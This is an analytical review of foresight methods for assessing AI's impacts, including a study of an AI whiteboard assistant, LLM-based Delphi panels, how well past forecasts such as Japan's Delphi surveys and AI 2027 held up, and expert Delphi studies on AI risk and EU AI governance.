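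For each product and method, one team had the AI assistant and another did not. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, and appeared beside the team's online whiteboard. The first version posted an idea of its own every few minutes, and one participant called it "patronising". The final version acted only on request, and could give a hint, refine an idea, group similar notes or look up real incidents. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the assistant.

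Five raters then scored every benefit, risk and mitigation for qualities such as plausibility, probability, novelty and severity. They came from a pool of 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. All of them worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. The raters agreed well (overall Kendall's W of 0.71), but their agreement doesn't mean that the risks they found plausible will occur.

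The Salieri teams listed 242 items with the assistant and 163 without it, an increase of 48%. Raters also judged the AI teams' risks more plausible, scoring them 3.86 out of 5 against 3.56, but novelty and uniqueness improved little or not at all. For the kidney system, quality was much the same with and without the assistant. The paper's text reports 22% more items there, but its table lists 138 with AI and 98 without, which is 41% more. The 22% matches the increase in benefits alone, from 27 to 33. The number of mitigations doubled, from 29 to 59.

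The researchers also noticed that the risks people came up with on their own were more systemic and longer-term, while those the assistant suggested were mostly about what the model might do wrong. This difference matters more than the number of risks because the exercise is meant to find later consequences. Teams that used the assistant when time was running out became, in one participant's words, "less critical of what the tool said".

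Although members of the Salieri teams with AI had listed more risks, they also finished less anxious and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97). Perhaps a risk looks manageable with a mitigation listed next to it, as one participant suggested. But nobody had built or tested those mitigations, so a reviewer should still be wary of an assessment process that makes developers more comfortable with their product.

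### Ratings by method

The researchers also compared the methods and reported that the structured ones had a clear advantage over free-form work, so they left free-form teams out of the kidney workshops. Their ratings support the claimed advantage for Empathy Mapping but barely for the Futures Wheel. The table gives the scores for risks, with plausibility and severity each rated from 1 to 5.

| Method | Salieri: risks | Plausibility | Severity | Kidney system: risks | Plausibility | Severity |
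|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | | | |
| Empathy Mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 54 | 3.71 | 3.30 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 14 | 3.79 | 3.95 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 | 14 | 3.68 | 3.88 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 6 | 2.72 | 3.52 |

For Salieri, Empathy Mapping beat free-form work on all six ratings of risks. The wheel's first ring scored about the same as free-form work, and its later rings scored lower on plausibility. Raters also expected the wheel's mitigations to be slightly less effective than the free-form teams' (between 3.41 and 3.52, depending on the ring, against 3.56). For the kidney system the order partly reversed, and raters judged the wheel's risks more severe than Empathy Mapping's in all three rings. No free-form teams worked on the kidney system, so it is unknown whether either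 method beat free-form work on a specialised product.

A third-ring consequence depends on two earlier ones, so it should be less likely than they are. The fall in plausibility from ring to ring is therefore a poor argument against the wheel, since any method designed to look further ahead will score lower on a scale that rewards likelihood. In the Salieri workshops, severity rose as plausibility fell, but by only 0.06 of a point between the first ring and the third. A team that wants a short list of risks for next month's release would do better with Empathy Mapping. If it wants to know how companions could affect friendships over ten years, it is more likely to find the ideas it needs in the outer rings, but someone has to check each one.

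The number of ideas is harder to compare. The Salieri rows add up to 256 risks, but the comparison with and without AI covers only 176. The larger figure probably includes the five design sessions, which also used Salieri. Both totals are 88 for the kidney system, which those sessions did not use. If the larger figure does include the design sessions, the wheel produced about 28 risks per session, free-form work 22 and Empathy Mapping 20, and some of these risks came from teams using the intrusive first version of the assistant.

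### One team per condition

Each combination of product, method and assistant had a single team. If the Salieri team that used the wheel without AI had a quiet member with excellent ideas and a loud member with none, any effect of that mix on the team's results would be attributed to the wheel.

The researchers modelled each quality score with two predictors, the method and the presence of AI, and treated all 176 risks as independent results. But the risks came from six groups, and ideas from one group resemble one another because the same people had them in the same conversation. The paper's lowest p-values, below 0.001, are therefore much too low.

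The evidence looks weaker when the unit of analysis is the team. Three Salieri teams had the assistant and three did not, and there are 20 ways to divide six teams into two groups of three. Even if all three teams with the assistant had outscored the other three, that would happen by chance one time in 20 if the assistant made no difference. The comparison of methods is weaker still, because each method had only two Salieri teams in the main study. If the methods were equally effective, both Empathy Mapping teams would outscore both free-form teams by chance one time in six.

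The mix of participants also favoured Empathy Mapping. In the main study, the paper lists eight of the nine people who used it on Salieri as AI experts, compared with four of nine for the wheel and four of eleven for free-form work. The model of participants' feelings accounted for AI expertise, but the model of quality did not. Experts may think of more plausible AI risks whichever method they use.

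A better experiment would need perhaps ten teams per method, the same mix of expertise in each, and an analysis that treats the team as the unit. With teams of five and three methods, that means 150 participants for one product, nearly three times as many as the ten workshops had. The experiment could also include backcasting, since GO-Science's 90-minute version would fit into a session of the same length.

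### Language models as a Delphi panel

The closest recent test of one of the four methods on AI risk has no human panel. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models as the panellists and mediator to avoid the months and fees that an expert panel takes, and gave each panellist a different professional persona. They checked accuracy against published results from three tests of how well AI agents hack computer systems. They hid one agent's success rate, showed five model panellists the rest of the results, and asked them to estimate the hidden rate.

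The estimates from the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. On all three tests, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the test, the correlation dropped to 0.30 on one test and below zero on the other two. The panel did well because the models already had a good deal of information about the agents. They have no comparable information about how Salieri's users will feel after a year.

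These accuracy checks also used a single round, so they don't show whether feedback and revision, the defining features of a Delphi, added anything. Lorenz and Fritz did run two rounds when they used model panels to repeat three earlier studies of human experts. The model panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities and diverged most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, which are common in impact assessment. In one of the human studies, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), only seven experts rated every task, and the researchers had to discard answers from two who had misread the question. Larger human studies of AI risk don't settle whether feedback helps either. Saeri and colleagues, for example, gave feedback to all their experts, so they had no comparison group without it.

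A model panel may be most useful before the real one meets. In the study on ransomware, the models' answers differed systematically from the experts'. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' written reasons, traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question, reworded it and got consistent estimates. Salieri's developers could test their draft questionnaire on a few models in an afternoon, before sending it to a dozen people who will each answer only two or three times. They could check whether the models take "dependence" to mean four hours of use a day or distress when the app is down.

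## Past exercises checked against what happened

Most of the experiments lasted a day or less, and many used questions with known answers. An impact assessment has to anticipate effects that take years, so comparing old exercises with what happened is a more relevant test. Few people do this. The fullest records cover Japan's national Delphi surveys and an annual conservation scan. For AI, the main records cover a forecasting tournament from 2022 and a scenario published in 2025.

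### How to score an old exercise

The grader takes each statement exactly as the organisers recorded it, collects evidence, and decides whether the statement came true by its date. The hit rate is the share of statements that came true on time. It means little without a comparison, such as the hit rate of people with no expertise or of a rule that assumes nothing will change.

If the participants gave probabilities, the grader can use the Brier score, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

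Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a panellist gives a 70% chance that a phone maker will release a free companion by March 2028. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. You can't tell much from a single score, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Graders therefore average over many questions.

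Dated Delphi statements can be checked against what happened, but horizon scans can be checked only in part. Finding what the scanners missed requires a list of every important development in the field, and nobody keeps one.

A scenario set without probabilities is harder still to check. Whatever happens by 2032 will fall roughly into one of the four cells of Salieri's matrix, so the team could always claim to have foreseen it. Backcasting can hardly be scored at all, because it starts from a desired future rather than a prediction, and that future may be decades away.

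### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest record of foresight surveys. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes it as the only country with an unbroken series. Each survey has two rounds, and the median answer becomes the predicted year for a topic such as "development of an HIV vaccine". During the ninth survey, 12 expert panels graded the first five, which date from 1971 to 1992 and contain 4,320 topics in total. They judged about 70% of the topics to be fully or partly realised.

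Most of that 70% is partial. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research organisation, breaks down the grades each survey received after roughly 20 years. The table below adds two ways of giving credit for partial results. For comparison, it includes the State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review whose writers grade their own predictions for the following 12 months. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses.

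| Exercise | Full hits | Partial | Misses | Hit rate with half credit for partials | Hit rate with full credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, first survey (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% | 64% |
| Japan, second survey (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% | 53% | 84% |
| Japan, third survey (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% | 46% | 71% |
| Japan, fourth survey (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% | 44% | 71% |
| Japan, fifth survey (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% | 68% |
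| State of AI Report (2018–2025) | 48% | 19% | 33% | 57% | 67% |

Counting only fully realised topics, the Japanese panels seem to have become much less accurate, falling from 28% to 10%. If partly realised topics count in full, the fifth survey did slightly better than the first. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the surveys looked 30 years ahead and some topics were not yet due. Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics keeps rising with time, while about 30% stay unrealised.

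*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), from the same institute, describes a later and more careful grading of 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys. Staff first looked for press releases and news reports on each topic, then sent the unclear ones to a network of experts. Specialists then reviewed the verdicts. The share of topics realized was again about 70%, counting partial realization.

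Yokoo's graders did not compare the years predicted in the Japanese surveys with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. Individual cases show that the errors can be large. In the sixth survey, experts expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. They answered just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, so their forecast was 18 years too late. The 1971 panel had expected a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000. Forecasts for treatments to stop cancer spreading were too early. The 1977 panel expected them in 1993, and each later panel moved the date later, until the ninth survey gave 2023 for the technique and 2032 for general use.

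The errors differ by field. Experts in the fifth survey expected 46 life science topics to be realised after 2010, but graders found 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two long-range topics arrived early. Transport and energy had low realisation rates overall, often because of cost. In communications, a rival technology often met the need first. The 1992 panel expected a worldwide ISDN network, a digital telephone system, by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary.

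The few AI and software topics show how much a grade depends on who gives it and when. The fifth panel expected AI that "mimics the thought process in the brain" by 2017, and the graders called this partly realised in 2009, years before anyone had built the kind of model behind today's chatbots. The second panel expected programming by voice to be practical by 1996, and the graders marked this unrealised for lack of demand. A grader today would probably mark it realised, because a developer can now speak a request to a coding agent and get a working program.

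Repeating the questions seems to matter less than any of this. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repetition moved the forecast dates for about 20% of topics two or three years later, a small shift compared with an 18-year error on cloning.

### The first global conservation scan

The annual conservation scans began in 2009, when the panel chose 15 little-known issues that might matter for biodiversity. After the tenth scan, *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced each issue through the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

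Eleven of the 15 issues, or 73%, turned out to matter at least moderately. That is a good result for topics the panel chose partly because few people had heard of them, and it gives Salieri's developers some reason to take a shortlist of weak signals seriously. The 73% doesn't measure how many important issues a scan misses. If 40 new issues became important to conservation over that decade, the scan found just over a quarter of them, and if 15 did, it found most.

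Eight of the nine reviewers had also been on the original panel, and "moderate" leaves room for judgement. A stricter review would ask outsiders to grade every issue on the 2009 longlist without telling them which ones made the final 15. If the rejected issues did just as well, the months of scoring and discussion did not improve the selection.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It had 169 participants, made up of 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions. The tournament had four stages over four months, and the organisers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. It resembles a Delphi in its repeated estimates and exchanged arguments,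 although a classical Delphi has no prizes.

Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute grades the forecasts on these in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
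| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad is treated as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But the four misses are not independent evidence, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

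On climate technology, the forecasters erred in the other direction and were too optimistic. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. The Japanese panels had similarly been too optimistic about energy and too cautious about a fast-moving science. Salieri's developers should expect a panel to predict companions' new abilities later than they arrive, though neither record covers the effects on users.

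The tournament also included a comparison with simpler methods, which the Japanese surveys and the conservation scan lack. Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. There were weak signs that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute notes that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

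Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions also did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, because participants who did well on them were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than those who did badly.

### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a single dated scenario in which an invented company, OpenBrain, automates its coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They aimed for predictive accuracy, which makes the scenario unusually easy to check against events. 2027 was their most likely single year, but their median dates were later, so they were not forecasting that everything would happen on the scenario's dates.

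In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, scored its 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. For example, the scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

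| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power. The length of coding task that AI can complete increased at 1.04 times the pace in the writers' model but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

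In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped older predictions from the evaluation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from that change. The clear misses they recorded included the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort. Their worst error was on how much public attention AI would get.

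The direction of the error then changed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarise METR's estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

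In February, *AI 2027* seemed to have forecast progress that was too fast, but by November its forecast was too slow on the measure that matters most to its plot. This reversal within nine months shows that early checks are weak evidence of a scenario's accuracy when its main events are still ahead. Outsiders cannot redo the November calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

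The same news makes the tournament's forecasts look worse. One of its open questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The two definitions differ, and they may be too confident again, but the tournament's forecasts give very little probability to progress at the pace METR describes.

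### Why a hit rate can mislead

Vague statements are easy to grade as hits. *AI 2027* said that agents in 2025 would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Its writers later judged this "broadly accurate", and almost any grader would have agreed. They also admit that some of their correct statements were already true when they published. A grader can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what would count against each prediction. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by an outside grader, did this for another AI forecast, an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The scorecard also listed the evidence that would change each verdict.

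A warning can look like a failed forecast if people heed it, as with Salieri's session limit, and *AI 2027* may have the same problem. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which could prevent the takeoff that the scenario describes. They make their dates conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown wouldn't count as a miss. That is more honest, but nobody will be able to score the dates if a serious slowdown occurs.

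Published records also come from exercises that lasted. Several countries dropped Delphi after the criticism of the 1970s, and nobody has gone back to check their panels' forecasts. The conservation scanners reviewed their first scan because they were still running scans ten years later. A company whose foresight exercise failed badly has little reason to publish a review of it.

Those who do publish have often graded their own work. Self-grading can be honest, and Lifland and Kokotajlo rated their own scenario fairly poorly in February. But the tournament's results are the most trustworthy, because the organisers fixed the questions in 2022 and anyone can look up an Olympiad result. Delphi estimates of AI risk made this year, such as those of Saeri and colleagues, are too recent to grade.

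### Accuracy or preparedness

Many foresight practitioners would judge an exercise by whether it helps an organisation respond well to a range of futures, rather than by its hit rate. Sarma and colleagues make this case for AI, noting that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. On this view, organisations need plans that can change and agreed triggers for changing them. One of Sarma and colleagues' triggers is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

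The tournament partly supports this argument. A planner who relied on the superforecasters' median and ignored every event below 5% would have ignored the possibility of an AI winning Olympiad gold, while one who prepared for anything plausible and consequential could have used the same forecast without much harm. But nobody can prepare for everything, and deciding which futures to spend money on depends partly on beliefs about what is likely. Poor accuracy therefore leads to poor preparation, even when nobody set out to predict.

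"Preparedness" can also become an excuse, because an organisation can always claim that an exercise made it readier. To test the claim, someone has to record beforehand which options the organisation prepared and what would trigger them. After the event, an evaluator can check how early the organisation noticed it, how quickly it acted and what that cost, and compare the results with those of similar organisations that ran no exercise.

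Suppose a rival collapses in 2029, its users lose their companions, and regulators give every company six months to offer copies. If Salieri's developers can do it in a week because they built the feature after writing the Hotel scenario, that is evidence of preparedness. A test of preparedness should also count the money they spent preparing for futures that never came. In the ten-year conservation review, Sutherland and colleagues did a small part of such a test by also looking at whether 12 organisations knew about the issues and had become involved in them.

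### Firms that prepared

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to measure the benefit of foresight to large European companies. They estimated how much foresight each firm needed, given how uncertain its surroundings were, and compared this with how mature its foresight practices were in 2008. They called a firm "vigilant" if its practices matched its need. The others were "vulnerable", "in danger" or "neurotic", the last meaning that they did more foresight than they needed. They then looked at the firms' results seven years later.

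In slides on the study, Rohrbeck (2018) reports that vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16% in 2015, compared with 12% for all firms. The often-quoted 33% advantage comes from this difference. The vigilant firms' market value had grown by 75%, three times the average of 25%, which publicity for the study describes as "200% higher" growth.

The researchers measured foresight practices in 2008 and performance in 2015, so performance cannot have caused the practices. They also judged practices against the need for foresight, which is more sensible than assuming that more foresight is always better.

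The comparison still can't show that foresight caused the profits. A well-managed company with money to spare may run a good foresight unit, but it would have prospered without one. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how the firms were performing before 2008, and even then a capable new chief executive could explain both the foresight unit and the profits. Firms that went bankrupt or were acquired before 2015 may also have dropped out of the comparison.

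The sample is small for such large claims. Aarhus University's *Corporate foresight improves company performance* puts it at 70 firms, and the World Economic Forum (2023) at close to 90. The university also says that only one company in five prepares strategically for changes in its market. If the vigilant group was about a fifth of the sample, it had 14 to 18 firms, and two or three with fast-rising share prices could account for much of the gap in market value.

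The larger problem for a team choosing a method is that the study measured each company's whole foresight practice, so it can't show whether a firm was vigilant because of its scanning, its scenarios or managers who listened to both. According to the university, only one company in 20 changes course because of its preparations, so the difference may lie mostly in what firms did after preparing.

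## Delphi studies of AI risk and AI policy

The latest Delphi studies of AI are too recent to judge for accuracy, but readers can check who answered, what the organisers asked, and whether the experts had a real chance to change their minds.

Most Delphi studies of AI deal with one sector. Ojanen and colleagues give examples from health care, education and manufacturing and, citing a 2025 review of such studies by Alon and colleagues, point out that few deal with governing AI. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Services by 2030* is typical in that its international panel of emergency care experts anticipated how AI might affect their own field. Salieri's developers would find little in it that applies to a companion app. They would find more in broader studies of the size of AI's risks or of AI policy.

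### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues' June 2026 study covers 24 risks, from fraud and discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The researchers took the list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Experts from 37 countries answered three questionnaires, in September, October and November 2025.

For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Suppose one expert gives these levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points. That expert sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the average severity is

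(5×1 + 15×2 + 30×3 + 30×4 + 20×5) / 100 = 3.45

Everyone did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

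Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance or risk. The researchers invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other panellists, apparently about 109 people, came through professional networks and a public form where anyone could nominate themselves. Nobody knows how many people saw the form and did not fill it in. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who nominated themselves may worry about AI more than other experts do. Only nine panellists said they worked at a leading AI company.

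Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a good result for a long questionnaire. Authorship may have helped, since many of the paper's 188 authors sat on the panel. If they knew they could become authors, they had a reason to finish, and perhaps also to want a striking result. The five authors who ran the study declare no competing interests. They kept answers anonymous and reported them only in aggregate.

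Saeri and colleagues give no figures for how far answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the feedback changed anyone's mind. The design probably limited movement. To save participants time, the researchers pre-filled later questionnaires with each person's earlier answers, which meant that only changing an answer took effort. The supplement's examples of feedback on severity come only from the third round, while those on vulnerability come from the second and third, so the experts may have had just one chance to revise their probabilities.

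The feedback was better than an average alone because panellists saw histograms, their colleagues' written reasons, and a language model's summary of those reasons. The summary for AI with goals of its own began with the views of experts who expected substantial to severe harm. The view that AI has no real goals came near the end, so a panellist in a hurry might have missed it.

### Catastrophe by 2030

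Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether a criminal uses them or the system itself goes wrong.

| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
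|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The average severities are nearly equal, so the chance of catastrophe is more informative. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities both average 3.49, but the panel thought dangerous capabilities more likely to end in catastrophe. The average also treats the steps on the scale as equal, although "substantial" covers up to 99 deaths and "severe" up to a million.

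With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often also the best placed to profit from it.

These reductions show little about any particular measure. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so one expert may have imagined a licensing law and another a few better filters. Almost anyone told to imagine sensible measures will also lower their estimate somewhat. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and suggest a separate Delphi study for that.

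### What a 21.5% chance measures

Each percentage is an average over the experts who rated that risk, and an average can hide disagreement. If eight experts say 5% and two say 85%, the average is 21%, an estimate none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe. They applied no consensus rule to the probabilities because the usual thresholds suit single ratings, not distributions. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average, and the range of opinion could be much wider.

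The definition of catastrophe also makes some risks look worse. It equates a million deaths with $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per death, far less than the value rich countries usually place on a life when assessing safety measures. An expert can therefore expect a financial catastrophe but few deaths. One panellist thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the yearly cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion. The scale has no level for that amount, since "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Over five years the losses would reach $100 billion, so two experts with identical beliefs could give different answers depending on whether they considered annual or total losses.

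The 18 risks are also not independent, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were. An AI system that helps to design a weapon counts under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and a single race between companies could make several other risks worse. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The researchers didn't ask for the joint probability and warn against inferring a high one.

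Panellists rated only the risks within their expertise, but they chose their own fields. Judging by the totals for each risk, the average panellist claimed expertise in about eight of the 24. The number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, which was one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. People who have chosen to study a risk may also consider it larger than outsiders do.

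Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people. The panel's higher figures could reflect bias, knowledge or its looser definition of disaster. In the 2022 tournament, the experts underestimated AI's progress by less than the superforecasters did, which is a reason not to dismiss expert worry. But those questions were about test scores, not how many people AI would hurt.

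### Agreement at the extremes

The experts also rated seven groups, from AI developers to the general public, on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. The researchers did use a consensus rule for these ratings. The panel judged AI users and people affected by AI without using it to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. It assigned most of the responsibility to general-purpose model developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

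The panel reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference follows from how medians work. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that more than half the raters chose 5, whereas a median of 3 can come from 11 raters of whom five chose 1, five chose 5 and one chose 3. "Moderately vulnerable" may therefore describe a panel that was evenly split. The study also gives two versions of its consensus rule. The main text requires more than 60% of ratings to be on the median, while the supplement requires more than 50%. A median of 5 always meets the supplement's threshold, but consensus also requires 90% of ratings to be within a point of the median.

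Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about who is exposed to a risk from disagreements about who should deal with it. The first kind is mostly factual, and better evidence could settle it. The second depends on views about causes and liability, so more data won't settle it. Salieri's team could sort its own disputes the same way. It can survey users to find out whether teenagers or retired people become more dependent on the app, but it would have to debate whether the app shop should share the blame.

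### The severity ranking and the experts' worries

At the end, all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list, including risks outside their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have been chosen by 12.5% on average. The leading risks were well above that level, but the panel had no common priority, since nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose even the most popular risk.

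Three of these five also appear in the severity table. The largest mismatch Saeri and colleagues mention is for overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. This category is the most relevant to Salieri's developers because its definition includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks outside their own field because those risks are in the news, or because they care about harms that the severity scale doesn't measure well. The second explanation is plausible for companion chatbots. The scale describes ten areas of harm, including deaths, lost money, discrimination and privacy, but not loneliness or damaged relationships. An expert who expects millions of people to withdraw from their friends would struggle to place that on the scale. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare (possible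 harm to AI systems themselves) out of their charts because the scale had no place for it either.

A product team that copied the severity ranking into its assessment would put emotional dependence near the bottom. It would do better to borrow the method of spreading 100 points and write new severity levels for its own product. For Salieri, "minor" might mean that a few users cut short an evening with friends, and "severe" might mean that one in ten has stopped seeing friends.

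### A Policy Delphi on European AI governance

Ojanen and colleagues wanted to know which policies experts favour and whether they expect those policies to happen. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 22 answered the first questionnaire. Nineteen answered the second, which closed in June. Seven of those 19 were new, so 29 people took part in all.

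In the first questionnaire, the experts rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for likelihood and once for desirability. The table gives the average ratings for six of them.

| Statement | Likelihood | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
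| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar ways to take part | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer in five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| Safety concerns severely restrict ever larger models | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU rules hinder innovation and drive companies and workers abroad | 2.64 | 1.86 |

The two policies the panel wanted most, global governance and citizen participation, both scored below the midpoint for likelihood. Ojanen and colleagues call this the "desirability-probability gap". They attribute it partly to slow lawmaking and partly to talk of an AI race, which makes cautious policies look like a way to fall behind.

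The gap is real but easy to overstate. An average of 2.91 is close to the middle of the scale, so the panel was unsure about global governance rather than convinced it was hopeless. The experts could also call a measure desirable without giving up another. When they had to rank five priorities, citizen participation came last by a small margin. An earlier panel was less keen on citizen participation, so expert panels can evidently reach opposite conclusions on similar questions. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks, Hatzakis and colleagues, 2023) reports that panel's Delphi on the ethics of AI, in which citizens' juries and formal regulation were among the least supported measures, as Ojanen and colleagues note.

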